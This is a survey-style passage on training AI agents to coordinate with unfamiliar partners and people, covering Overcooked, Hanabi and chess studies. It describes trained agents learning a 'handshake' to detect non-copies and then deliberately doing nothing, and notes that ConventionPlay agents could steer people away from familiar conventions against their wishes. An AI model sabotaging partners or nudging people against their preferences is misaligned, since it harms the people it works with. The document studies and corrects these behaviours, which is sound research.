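In Strouse and colleagues' study, the clone-trained agent beat self-play but delivered no more soups with people than an agent from a group that had trained together. Carroll and colleagues had found a clear advantage over that kind of training in 2019, but the conditions in the later study were less favourable to clones. Strouse and colleagues trained a group of 32 agents, compared with three in the 2019 study, and made their clones from five games per kitchen, about a third as much data as Carroll and colleagues used. Their study therefore doesn't show that human data is of no use. Participants also liked the clone-trained agent better than the one from the group, even though the scores were no different.

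Agents trained separately may not differ in ways that matter. Two cooks might take different paths round the kitchen but divide the work in the same way, so either could replace the other. Sarkar and colleagues therefore designed CoMeDi, which builds a pool by looking for agents with incompatible conventions. It trains the agents one at a time, rewarding each new one for scoring well with a copy of itself and badly with the agent already in the pool that it works best with.

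An agent can satisfy that rule and get a low cross-play score without adding a new way of cooking to the pool. For example, it might begin each game by putting a plate in an odd place. A copy of the agent would pick the plate up, so if the partner doesn't, the agent can tell that it isn't playing with a copy and do nothing for the rest of the game. Sarkar and colleagues call this a handshake.

Their solution is to begin some practice games with a random mixture of moves from self-play and cross-play, then switch to self-play without warning. An agent that started sabotaging because its handshake had failed would now lose points with its own copy. The full objective for a new convention is

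self-play score − α · cross-play score + β · mixed-play score

where α and β are weights. In a small game in which two players move along a beam, agents trained with β at zero stepped off the beam in 16% of cross-play games, at a heavy cost to both players. With β at 0.5 they never did, and they scored perfectly with themselves. With β at 1, the new convention was identical to the old one in 24% of games, so too much of this correction undoes the variety.

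In a study with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, an agent trained on the CoMeDi pool averaged 3.68 points. The same method without the correction for handshakes averaged 2.48, and self-play averaged 2.08. The agent did slightly better than an expert human partner, who averaged 3.25 (p = .045).

### Partners that can follow only some conventions

In all these pools, each member keeps to its own way of playing. An agent trained with them learns to work out what its partner is doing and adapt to it, even when the partner would have been willing to switch to a better strategy. The agent never learns to lead, because its training partners would not have followed.

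*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) compares the situation to a chef joining a new kitchen. She can fit in with the existing division of work or suggest a better one, hoping the others can manage it. The better choice depends on what they know how to do. Most chefs can chop and sauté vegetables, but only some can use a particular specialised tool.

ConventionPlay trains agents at three levels:

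- Level 0 consists of 30 to 40 self-play agents, each with one fixed convention. The researchers pair every agent with every other and group together those that score well with the same partners. Each group counts as one convention.
- Each level 1 agent learns a best response to level 0 agents from some of the groups, at least two but never all of them. It can switch between those conventions but cannot follow the rest.
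- The level 2 agent is the final product. It learns a best response to a mixture of both lower levels, so it cannot know at the start of a game whether its partner is fixed or adaptable, or which conventions the partner can follow.

An agent can only find out whether its partner can follow a better convention by trying it. Suppose a game has 20 rounds, and the partner opens with a convention worth 2 points a round when another is worth 5. An agent that goes along with the first convention gets 40 points. If it spends four rounds trying the second, scoring nothing during those rounds, it ends up with 80 points if the partner switches and 32 if the agent has to give up. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of a switch is above one in six. If the partner needed ten rounds to catch on, the chance would have to be above two in three. Trying the better convention is therefore much less worthwhile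 with a slower partner, even one that could eventually learn it.

The final ConventionPlay agent learned to probe. In a game where two players have to choose matching actions, it kept trying alternatives for three to six rounds before adopting a fixed partner's convention. Most other agents settled on that convention within one to three rounds.

Sriraman and colleagues tested it in that game and two others. In one, the players have to meet at one of six landmarks. In the other, they build an object together in one of five ways, passing it back and forth and switching tools. The table shows how much of the best possible score with each partner the agents achieved when every convention was worth a different amount:

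| Game | Fixed partner: Fictitious Co-Play | Fixed partner: ConventionPlay | Adaptable partner: Fictitious Co-Play | Adaptable partner: ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | 95% | 86% | 39% | 81% |
| Meeting at a landmark | 87% | 97% | 75% | 91% |
| Building an object | 53% | 63% | 18% | 67% |

The advantage with adaptable partners is large, especially in the building game, where agents trained only to follow often got stuck, each waiting for the other to commit to a way of building the object. In that game, an agent trained on a CoMeDi pool with the same learning method earned only 5% of the possible score with adaptable partners.

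Sriraman and colleagues report that probing lowers the score by no more than 5% with fixed partners. That seems a little low, since ConventionPlay achieved 9 percentage points less of the possible score than Fictitious Co-Play in the matching game. The gain from steering also depended on how the partner adapted. With hand-written partners that switched only after seeing an action they recognised, ConventionPlay achieved 51% in the matching game and Fictitious Co-Play 49%. Steering generally helped little when all conventions were worth the same.

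No people took part, which matters more here than for most methods because a probe is a deliberate mismatch. A program loses a few points to it, but a person may conclude that the agent is broken or hasn't understood. The joint score also ignores the effort of changing habits, so an agent trained this way would steer people from a familiar convention to a slightly better one whenever the expected points justified it, whether or not they wanted to switch.

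### Social norms as explicit rules

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, used human data to look for what distinguished games that went well from those that went badly. They turned what they found into instructions instead of copying what people did.

In their game, one player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and their paths cross. Players can change only their speed. Each starts with 50 points, loses some while speeding up or slowing down, and gains 50 for crossing first. A collision erases both scores and deducts 150 points from the pedestrian and 100 from the vehicle. Unlike in Overcooked, the players have separate scores, and each wants to cross first, but both want to avoid a collision.

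From 3,456 games between 96 people, Yang and colleagues drew three principles:

- Outcome predictability: in good games, it is clear early on who will cross first. The researchers trained a network to estimate the probability of each outcome (pedestrian first, vehicle first or collision) and measured the remaining uncertainty by its entropy, −Σ p · log₂ p. If all three outcomes are equally likely, this is 1.58 bits. If one has a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, it is about 0.57.
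- Value alignment: one player claims priority and the other gives way. The researchers expressed how much each player seemed to care about the other's progress as an angle, from 0° (only their own) to 90° (only the other's). In good games, the two angles quickly came to add up to about 90°.
- Advantage awareness: the player who starts closer or faster goes first. The vehicle, which has less to lose in a collision, can be slightly more assertive.

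The last of these works much like a convention in Lewis's sense. Either order of crossing would work, and the players choose one using something both can see. It mattered especially when agents played with copies of themselves. Without it, the copies scored lower because they had no way to take different roles.

The researchers added the principles to the instructions of language models. These models are too slow to play in real time, so the researchers trained small networks to imitate the choices of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The networks then played live with 24 new participants, who thought they were playing with each other. Each person played 72 games, divided among four versions of the agent. One had only a description of the game, one was told to infer the other player's intention first, one was told to prioritize avoiding a collision over going first, and one had the three principles.

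With the principles, the two players' combined score was nearly four times as high as with the description alone, and 43% higher than that of the original pairs of people. The participants also scored more with this agent than with any other, averaging 68 points, so the agent did not gain at their expense. But the combined score was only 12% higher than with the agent that put avoiding collisions first, so a much simpler instruction gave most of the improvement over the baseline.

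Yang and colleagues also trained agents to imitate the human games directly. In simulated matches, none of these imitators did as well as the agent with the principles. The imitator trained only on the best games did worse than those also trained on poorer ones. The researchers suggest that it never learned how to recover when coordination broke down. Keeping only the successful games when cleaning up human data, as Carroll and colleagues partly did, may therefore produce a worse partner. But these matches were between programs, so they do not show how well people would have worked with the imitators.

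### Where live trials disagree with simulation

The study also allows an unusually direct check on testing agents with recordings of people. Before the live games, Yang and colleagues let five language models take over from a human player at 6,924 moments in the recordings, for two seconds at a time, while the other player continued as recorded. In this test, inferring the other player's intention did not significantly improve on the plain description for several of the models, and putting safety first looked too cautious.

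In the live games both did much better. The agent with the principles scored nearly four times the baseline and 51% more than the one that inferred intentions, which must therefore have scored about two and a half times the baseline. The cautious agent came a fairly close second. Some disagreement between the two tests is unsurprising, because they measured different things and the live agents used only one of the five models. The results may also differ because slowing down helps mainly when the other person notices and goes ahead, which someone in a recording can't do.

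Scores between programs can also overstate how well an agent will do with a typical person. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trains agents with varied partners that play suboptimally. In a test, 40 people played one-minute games of Overcooked with these agents and with agents trained by rival methods. Training with varied partners still helped, but scores were generally lower than in games between programs. The researchers attribute this to differences in how much Overcooked the participants had played.

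A pool of training partners can also leave out common human behavior. *PopGen* (2026) tested Overcooked agents with partners that did only part of the job. Some filled the pot but never served, and others served but never fetched an onion. Agents trained with self-play and Fictitious Co-Play concentrated on dishing up soup. They did almost nothing if the partner was already doing that, so neither method had prepared its agent for the common case of a human who prefers to serve. With a partner that filled the pot but did not start it cooking, the self-play agent fetched a dish about 22 times a game and never served any soup.

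Adding conventions helps only if people use them. Sarkar and colleagues checked which of the eight conventions in their pool their 25 participants had followed. When the situation clearly matched one convention, half the time it was the first, which ordinary self-play had found. Three of the eight never came up. But five participants mostly followed a convention other than the first, and nobody kept to one throughout, so an agent that knew only the most popular convention would often have been wrong.

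These figures also cast doubt on ConventionPlay's equal weighting of conventions. Sriraman and colleagues point out that self-play finds some conventions much more easily than others, which leaves the harder ones underrepresented in a training pool. Giving every convention equal weight raised scores by up to 40% in one of their games, but the test partners in that game were also spread equally across the conventions. Sarkar and colleagues' participants were not, so for human partners it would probably be better to set the weights from even a small sample of people playing.

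Varying the task can partly make up for shortcomings in the training partners. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent trained in many kitchens might have to learn more general ways of coordinating. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* combines varied kitchens with a partner pool that includes half-trained agents. The final agent also learns to predict what the kitchen will look like at the next step, which it cannot do well without anticipating its partner's actions.

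In a simple game where two players have to meet at one of two goals, agents were tested with new partners and new goal locations. A self-play agent trained on many layouts scored only about half as much as an agent trained on many layouts with varied partners. In Overcooked, the 73 participants scored highest in both kitchens with the agent trained on varied layouts and partners, although it had never practised in either kitchen and most of the other agents had trained specifically for each. Participants also rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating.

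The agent's internal state carried information about its partner's skill, but it had trained only with partners that had already stopped learning. The adaptable partners in ConventionPlay can switch between conventions they already know, but they also cannot learn new ones. A person who plays for an hour gets better at the game and at interpreting the agent's behavior, and none of these training pools contains a partner who improves in this way.

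## Private signals learned in self-play and how to remove them

Training two agents together from scratch gives each a partner that keeps improving. The agents adapt to each other, but they also settle on meanings for their actions that nobody outside the pair could guess.

### How a hint gets a private meaning

A private signal is an action whose meaning only agents trained together know. In Hanabi, the hint "blue" literally tells a player which of her cards are blue, but *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of agents that use it to mean "play your leftmost card".

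Such a signal can arise without anyone designing it. Early in training, both copies act almost at random. Suppose one of them happens to hint blue slightly more often when its partner's leftmost card is playable. The partner then scores a little more by playing that card after a blue hint. This makes the hint more useful in the same situation, and further training turns the coincidence into a rule. A yellow hint would have acquired the same meaning if chance had favoured it instead.

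Many such rules are possible. A hint can name one of five colours or five numbers, and a player may want her partner to play or discard any of five cards, so the ten hints can be matched to the ten instructions in more than 3.6 million ways. Real hints are more limited, because a player can only name a colour or number in her partner's hand. Still, pairs trained separately are unlikely to agree on a rule. Hu and colleagues found an agent that used one colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its partner from another training run took it to mean "play your second". Twelve agents trained by the same self-play method, with slightly different networks, averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with copies of themselves and 2.52 with each other.

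### Training with partners that have stopped learning

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) measured the same failure in a version of Overcooked with three salads. Each salad needs ingredients from both sides of the kitchen, so the two cooks have to choose the same salad, and they cannot talk. Agents succeeded 100% of the time with the partners they had trained with and 18.75% with partners from other training runs.

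Some of those failures come from choosing different salads, which is an ordinary clash of conventions. That can't explain all of them, because at least a quarter of the new pairings will agree on the salad, however the nine pairs divide the three salads among themselves. Biswas and colleagues found that even agents that had settled on the same salad often failed together. These agents had apparently come to depend on details of their training partner's behaviour that had nothing to do with the recipe.

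The remedy in *NestRL* is to train agents in levels and let only one level learn at a time:

- Level 0 consists of simple hand-written cooks, each committed to one salad.
- Each level 1 agent practises with several of these cooks and has to work out which one it is facing.
- The level 2 agent, the final product, practises with several level 1 agents.

If a level 1 agent started holding up a plate to mean "tomato", the hand-written cook would carry on as before, so the gesture would bring no reward. ConventionPlay uses similar levels but starts from self-play agents, which may already have private signals.

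Biswas and colleagues prove that no private signals emerge at any level if level 0 has none, the lower levels stay frozen, and each new agent learns to do as well as possible with every partner in its pool. The result is narrow because they define a signalling convention as one that fails with every other way of playing, so an agent that does well with signal-free partners cannot have one, almost by definition. The proof does not exclude quirks that help with some partners and do no harm with others. For example, a level 1 agent will react arbitrarily to situations it never met in training, and a level 2 agent could learn to exploit those reactions.

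Nested training removed most of the problem. The co-trained agents' success rate fell by 81 percentage points when they met new partners, while agents trained in levels by six different methods lost between 5 and 28 points. Five of the six were existing methods, and their success rates with new partners that could adapt rose from 35–56% after their usual training to 68–92% after nested training. The level 1 agents learned to wait and see what their partner was making. The level 2 agent had practised with partners that wait, so it learned to go first, and it committed to a salad before its partner in 80% of games.

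Twenty-five people then cooked with the NestRL agent and with PACE, the strongest competing method. They delivered the salad in 79.6% of games with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE, and they improved over the five games of a round only with NestRL. PACE gained 27 percentage points in simulation when it trained in levels, so testing that version with people would have shown more clearly how much of the benefit comes from training in levels.

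Someone also has to write the bottom level by hand, which is easy for three salads, but nobody could write out all the sensible ways to play Hanabi.

### Other-Play and the lever game

In 2020, Hu and colleagues proposed Other-Play, a training method that does not need hand-written partners. They explain it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

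In a game with nine levers worth 1 point and one worth 0.9, two players score only if they choose the same lever. Agents in self-play settle on one of the 1-point levers. A separately trained agent will have settled on the same lever about one time in nine, so the two agents' expected score together is about 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one that differs from all the others, and two separately trained agents that both choose it for that reason score 0.9.

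To turn this into a training rule, the designers list the game's symmetries, which are the ways to relabel it without changing its rules or payoffs. Swapping two 1-point levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not. If J(π₁, π₂) is the expected joint score of the two players' policies and φ is a symmetry, then

self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂)

Other-Play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all φ

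Suppose an agent pulls the 0.9 lever with probability p and one of the others the rest of the time. Relabelling leaves the 0.9 lever where it is, but it moves the partner's choice among the other nine at random. The average score is therefore

0.9p² + (1 − p)² / 9

This is 0.11 when p is 0 and 0.9 when p is 1, and no value in between does better than 0.9.

The five colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so Other-Play randomly relabels them for each copy of the agent separately at the start of every practice game. One agent's "blue" may be the other's "yellow", so a rule about blue no longer helps them score. Other-Play raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32. When the agents were also trained to predict which cards were playable, that average was 17.65 without Other-Play and 22.07 with it. Agents paired with copies of themselves scored about 24 in all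 four cases.

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all three lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% with the self-play agent. (The averages include points scored before the last life was lost, which the official rules would not count.) In cross-play, with partners that differed only in their random starting point, the self-play agent had averaged 20.99, close to Other-Play's 22.07, so the large difference with people would have been hard to predict from cross-play scores.

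Relabelling removes only signals that treat interchangeable things differently. It leaves rules that treat all colours alike, and one of the Other-Play agents used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". The designers also have to know the symmetries, and Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, note that finding them is computationally hard. Other-Play also doesn't help when all the options are interchangeable. In the driving game, the only options are left and right, which are mirror images, so an Other-Play pair would match half the time whatever it did.

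### Reading past actions as if they were random

Other-Play hides the labels that a private signal depends on. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) instead changes what the agent concludes from its partner's actions. If a partner reveals that a card is green, the agent can be certain of the color, but inferring that the card is also playable depends on knowing how the partner chooses hints.

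Off-belief learning removes that inference by having the agent interpret all past actions as if a fixed policy, π₀, had chosen them. In the simplest version, π₀ acts at random. When planning ahead, the agent assumes everyone will follow the new policy, π₁.

Suppose a card that is known to be green has a 30% chance of being playable. If a partner gives a hint 90% of the time when the card is playable and 10% of the time when it isn't, receiving the hint raises that chance to 79%. A random player would give the hint equally often in both cases, so the chance would stay at 30%.

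In symbols, let h be what the agent has seen so far, and let τ be a full history of the game, including the hidden cards. The method has three steps:

B(τ | h) = P(τ | h, if everyone had played π₀)

Q(h, a) = average over τ from B of [reward for a + expected later score if everyone plays π₁]

π₁(a | h) ∝ exp(Q(h, a) / T)

The first line gives the agent's belief about the hidden cards, the second gives the value of each action under that belief, and the third gives a policy that favours higher-value actions. When T is close to zero, the agent almost always takes the highest-value action.

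During training, after the agent chooses an action, the program draws a new set of hidden cards from B, simulates the action and the partner's reply with those cards, and trains the agent on the resulting score. A chance link between blue hints and the cards actually dealt cannot raise this score, because the program replaces the dealt cards before calculating it.

The assumption about the future matters as much as the one about the past. Hu and colleagues show this with a small game. Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog. She can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Bob then either guesses the pet, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or stops for half a point.

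Self-play agents use the light as a code for the animal. When separately trained agents are paired, their codes match about half the time, earning 10 points, and otherwise they lose 10. An off-belief Bob assumes Alice has acted at random, so he learns nothing from the light. Alice therefore gives up some points to show him the pet, and they net 5 points every time. An Alice who also expects Bob to act at random from now on has no reason to show him the pet, so she ends the game for 1 point.

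For a given π₀ and T, π₁ is unique, so separately trained agents should in principle end up with the same policy. This guarantee holds only when players take turns. If both move at once, as in the driving game, off-belief learning is the same as self-play and could settle on either side of the road.

An agent that ignores all conventions also misses reasonable inferences. For example, a partner that passes up a move that looks good may know something the agent doesn't. Off-belief learning adds such inferences back one level at a time. From level 2 up, each agent interprets past actions as if an agent one level below had chosen them. The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. The human clone imitates games from an online platform.

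| Agent | With a copy | With a separately trained agent | With a human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 agents score about three points lower than agents that use conventions, a fairly small loss given that strangers can understand them. Higher-level agents recover those points and still work with partners from other training runs, because every run builds its conventions in the same order from the same starting point.

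Agents at different levels do not always work well together. Fukushima and Puphal paired level 1 with level 5 and got an average score of 19.33, lower than the 21.09 that level 1 scores with a copy of itself. Level 5 takes a colour hint as a sign that the card is playable, but level 1 may only have meant the colour. When level 5 played a card right after such a hint, the play failed 13.3% of the time, compared with about 1% when its partner was also level 5. The agent with the deeper inferences therefore made most of the extra mistakes, because it read too much into its simpler partner's hints.

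### What a literal reader misses

People rely on conventions too, so an agent that removes them all may fail to understand what a human partner means. How much this matters depends on how much people use conventions when they play and whether an agent can do without them.

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, AH2AC2, to test this in Hanabi without recruiting people for every experiment. They trained AI clones of human players on more than 147,000 games from hanab.live, a site whose players use a published system called the H-group conventions. They then improved the clones through self-play, with a penalty for departing from human play. The two-player clones lost all their lives in 11–18% of games before this second stage and in 0.1% or fewer afterwards. Researchers can use 3,079 of the human games for training, but the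 clones used as test partners stay on a private server, so nobody can train against them directly.

| Two-player agent | Average with the human stand-ins |
|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 4 | 21.04 |
| Best response to a clone made from the released games | 19.41 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 |
| Self-play | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions | 9.91 |
| Clone made from the released games | 2.12 |

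The stand-ins averaged 22.76 when playing with each other. Off-belief learning came close to that without any human data and beat every method that used the released games. A best response to a clone made from all the games did even better, at 22.59, so the other methods seem to have had too little human data rather than the wrong kind. Fictitious Co-Play, which did very well with people in Overcooked, did poorly here.

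Level 4 off-belief agents do much worse with a stricter partner, which weakens this answer to the objection. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) also tested agents with Will-Hanabi, a program that follows the basic H-group rules. In its tests, the level 4 agents averaged 19.70 with the AH2AC2 stand-ins and only 5.19 with Will-Hanabi. The stand-ins may be more forgiving because they take the whole history of a game into account, which Dizdarević and colleagues say lets them allow for a partner with different conventions. It's unclear which of the two is more like a person, because Dizdarević and colleagues have not yet tested the stand-ins against real players.

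Fukushima and Puphal's method shows which conventions the agents lack. They calculate how often plays should fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view, and subtract the actual failure rate. They call the difference the convention gap. It was 1.6 percentage points for level 1 off-belief agents, 21.7 for level 5 agents and 26 for people.

Much of this gap comes from a rule that people and the higher-level agents share. They play a card as soon as their partner points out its colour. If the hint conveyed only the colour, 41% of these plays would be expected to fail at level 5, but only 0.8% do. People benefit from the rule about as much.

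The main difference is a move called the finesse, in which a player hints at one card to get their partner to play another. In 193 cases, a person played a card they had received no hints about, right after a colour hint about a different card. Based on the literal content of the hints, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. Level 5 agents almost never make this play. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the agents may be unable to learn it, because off-belief learning interprets each hint as if a fixed earlier policy had given it, and none of the earlier policies uses hints in this way.

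The same study shows that removing private signals one by one can fail because agents can use other signals in their place. When the researchers blocked level 5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the agents often played it on their next turn instead, still without knowing its number. Blocking the eight most important kinds of conventional play one at a time reduced the score by a total of 0.77 points, but blocking all eight together reduced it by 1.84. The agents were not learning during this test, and might have found more substitutes with further training.

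Imitating people does not reliably preserve their rarer conventions either. Fukushima and Puphal trained one clone on 1,700 of the released human games and another on about as many games played by the level 5 agent. The human clone kept the colour rule, but for plays made after a colour hint about a different card, its convention gap was −6 points, compared with 61 for people. When it played a newly drawn card that no hint had touched, it failed 95.5% of the time. The level 5 clone kept most of that agent's conventions, so the small amount of data cannot be the only reason the human clone lost some of people's.

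The choice of partner may also have contributed. The human clone was too weak to finish a game with a copy of itself, so the researchers tested it with a level 5 agent, which does not give finesse hints. Even a clone that had learned the finesse perfectly would have misread that partner. The AH2AC2 stand-ins learned from far more games and may have kept more of the rare conventions.

The aim, then, should be to remove signals that a partner has no way of knowing and keep the ones she already uses. Shih and colleagues try to store the two kinds of knowledge separately. Their agent's policy with partner i is proportional to a product:

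πᵢ(a | s) ∝ g(a | s) · cᵢ(a | z)

Here s is the situation, g is a network shared across all partners, and cᵢ is a small network for partner i that receives a summary, z, from g. Training pushes g towards the average of the best responses to all the partners. If only one action works, g selects it for every partner. If several would work, g spreads its probability among them and cᵢ selects the one that partner i uses. For a new partner, the agent keeps g and trains a new c. This still takes practice with each new partner, which an explanation might make unnecessary.

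### Conventions stated in words

People who play Hanabi together can simply agree on conventions before they start. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, use a written instruction to decide which convention an agent learns. During training, a language model reads the instruction and the partner's last move and judges whether each possible action fits. The agent then chooses the action with the highest value of

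Q(h, a) + λ · log p(a | instruction, partner's last move)

where p comes from the language model's judgements and λ sets how much they count. This works like the penalty for departing from human play, except that the anchor is an instruction instead of a clone. The language model does not need to be good at the game, because it only tips the balance between conventions that score about equally well.

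With one instruction, agents learned to use colour hints for playable cards, and with another they used number hints. Both kinds scored about as well with copies as agents trained without instructions. Ten people then played one game under each of three conditions:

| Partner | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 9.80 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction not shown | 7.80 | 6 of 10 |
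| Instructed agent, instruction shown | 18.70 | 1 of 10 |

The instructed training did not help people who had not seen the instruction. Telling people the rule did help, and the training had made the agent follow a rule short enough to explain. Hu and Sadigh did not test whether describing the ordinary agent would have helped as much. That agent mixed colour and number hints, so a description of it would probably have been longer and harder to use.

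Chirra and colleagues went further by having coding agents, language models that can write and run programs, write the whole policy as code. Each agent received the rules of a game and had up to two hours to write a program that would work well with independently written partners. It could test its drafts against copies of themselves or against other partners it had written, but it could not see programs from other runs or use the internet.

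They tested this in Overcooked V2, a redesign of the game for studying coordination with strangers. In one kitchen, where the cooks have to settle on a convention as they play, self-play agents averaged 145 points with copies of themselves and −81 with each other. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 174 with copies and 172 with each other. But in another kitchen of the same type, programs written by Claude Opus 5 averaged 209 with copies and 120 with each other.

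In Hanabi, some of the coding agents also received a description of the basic H-group conventions:

| Agent | With a copy | With AH2AC2 stand-ins | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.12 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Fable's programs, no description | 20.55 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Fable's programs, with description | 21.81 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by Fable's program | 24.31 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

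The programs Fable wrote from the description scored almost as high with Will-Hanabi as Will-Hanabi does with itself (21.05), and they could also carry out the finesse. So a written rule can convey a convention that is too rare for a small clone to learn. But the description slightly lowered Fable's score with the AH2AC2 stand-ins, perhaps because the people they imitate also use techniques beyond the basic rules.

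The programs were weaker than neural networks at Hanabi itself. Chirra and colleagues suspect this is because it is hard to write code that tracks everything a long game implies. So they trained a neural network in self-play and penalized it whenever it was unlikely to choose the program's move. This network, shown in the last row of the table, plays as well with copies of itself as the best earlier agents do with theirs, and it also understands Will-Hanabi.

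Independent runs of one language model might agree because they learned from the same text. The models knew the H-group conventions fairly well beforehand, which helps explain Fable's 14.87 with no description. But GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the Overcooked V2 kitchens, and its programs still beat all the earlier methods there. Programs by different companies' models also worked together, including in two new kitchens. Relying on shared background knowledge can be legitimate, since people do it with strangers too. None of these tests included people, though, so they don't show whether an ordinary player also has the knowledge that language models share.

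The designers' instructions still matter a great deal. Chirra and colleagues repeated the Overcooked V2 experiment but told the coding agents to maximise the score with copies. More capable models then scored higher with copies, but the gap between those scores and their scores with independently written partners also widened. When the same models were told to work well with strangers, the more capable ones were more compatible.

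## Leaving a weaker partner in a position it can handle

A partner can understand everything an agent signals and still be unable to continue from the position it leaves her in. Chess players who study with computers have this problem when they play the move an engine recommends and then cannot find the moves that make it good. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for people, because a "winning" position may be winning only for a player who can find a precise series of best moves.

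In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade and colleagues turn this complaint into a criterion. A strong agent should play so that a much weaker one could take over at any moment and still do well. The agent does not have to explain its moves, which is useful in chess, where a good move may have no short explanation. The criterion also requires more than the tolerance of weak play that agents learn from half-trained partners in Overcooked, because here the weaker player has to continue from the position the stronger one leaves.

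### Two games for mixed teams

To test the criterion, the researchers had teams play each other, each made up of one strong and one weak program. The weak program was Maia 1100, a network trained to predict the moves of people rated 1100 on the website Lichess, about the 20th percentile of players there. Maia does not look ahead, and it makes human-like mistakes. The strong program was usually Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. The version in these tests plays at a rating of about 3050, higher than any human's.

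In the first game, a coin flip before every move decides which teammate makes it, and the two cannot consult. The strong program therefore has to leave positions that Maia can play, without letting a superhuman opponent take advantage. The second game is hand and brain, a variant popular with human players. The "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" decides which knight to move and where. The strong program is always the brain. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he is the brain for a weaker hand, he often picks a move that suits his partner instead of the best one.

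Hamade and colleagues built three agents to take Leela's place on one of the teams:

- The tree agent adds a search to Maia. It explores future positions using only Maia's own predictions and evaluations, so the lines it considers are ones that Maia would be likely to play.
- The expector looks a short way ahead, using models of the other players and a strong engine to evaluate the results.
- The attuned agent is Leela with further training on games between mixed teams, from a set of 10,000.

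In the coin-flip game, the expector chooses the move

m\* = argmax over m of E[w | m, s], with s drawn from {00, 01, 10, 11}

Here w is the probability of winning, and s records who makes the next two moves, first for the opponents and then for the agent's own team (1 for the strong player, 0 for the weak one). The four cases are equally likely. Suppose the agent is choosing between a sharp move and a quiet one, with these chances of winning:

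| Opponents' next mover | Own team's next mover | Sharp move | Quiet move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 60% | 55% |
| Strong | Weak | 30% | 49% |
| Weak | Strong | 70% | 60% |
| Weak | Weak | 40% | 52% |
| Average | | 50% | 54% |

An ordinary engine evaluates moves as if both sides will play strongly. So it picks the sharp move, at 60%, over the quiet move, at 55%, while the expector picks the quiet move.

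In hand and brain, the agent names the piece type with the highest average chance of winning, w, weighted by how likely Maia is to make each move with that piece. Suppose the best knight move wins 70% of the time, but Maia would find it only two times in five and otherwise play one that wins 40% of the time. Naming the knight then gives an average of 52%, so naming the bishop is better if all its likely moves win 55% of the time.

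### Better partners that are worse at chess

The table below gives each agent's win share against Leela, counting a draw as half a win. In the two team games, Maia 1100 was the weak player on both sides. Where the paper reports two slightly different figures, the table shows both.

| Agent | Coin-flip game | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 55–56.5% | 14% |
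| Attuned | 55% | 55–56% | 12.5% (coin-flip version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three agents were better teammates than Leela but lost heavily to it when playing alone. The tree agent, which did best as a brain, scored almost nothing in ordinary chess. Maia itself did very badly in the strong player's role (last row), so a weaker program isn't a better partner simply because it resembles Maia.

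Another version of the attuned agent was trained only on Leela's moves from the mixed games, not on those of Maia, the weaker player. It scored 36.5% against Leela in ordinary chess, far more than the original agent, but only 52% in the coin-flip game. Training on Maia's moves as well had made the original agent worse at ordinary chess but a slightly better partner.

### Help for a partner and traps for an opponent

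To find out where the gains came from, Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move lowered the team's probability of winning. In the coin-flip game, the expector lost an average of 1.37 percentage points per move, compared with 1.16 for the opposing Leela. But the Maia on the expector's team lost 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for the Maia on the other team. The expector's moves were slightly worse than Leela's, but its partner's advantage over the opposing Maia more than made up for that.

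That difference could arise because the expector's partner played better, which is cooperation, or because the weak opponent played worse, which is not. The researchers separated these effects with two simplified versions of the expector. One looked no further than the opponents' next move, so it could set traps but could not plan for its partner. The other looked two moves ahead but assumed that Leela would always move for the opponents, so it had no weak opponent to trap. In the example above, the version that sets traps would play the sharp move, and the version that plans for its partner would play the quiet one.

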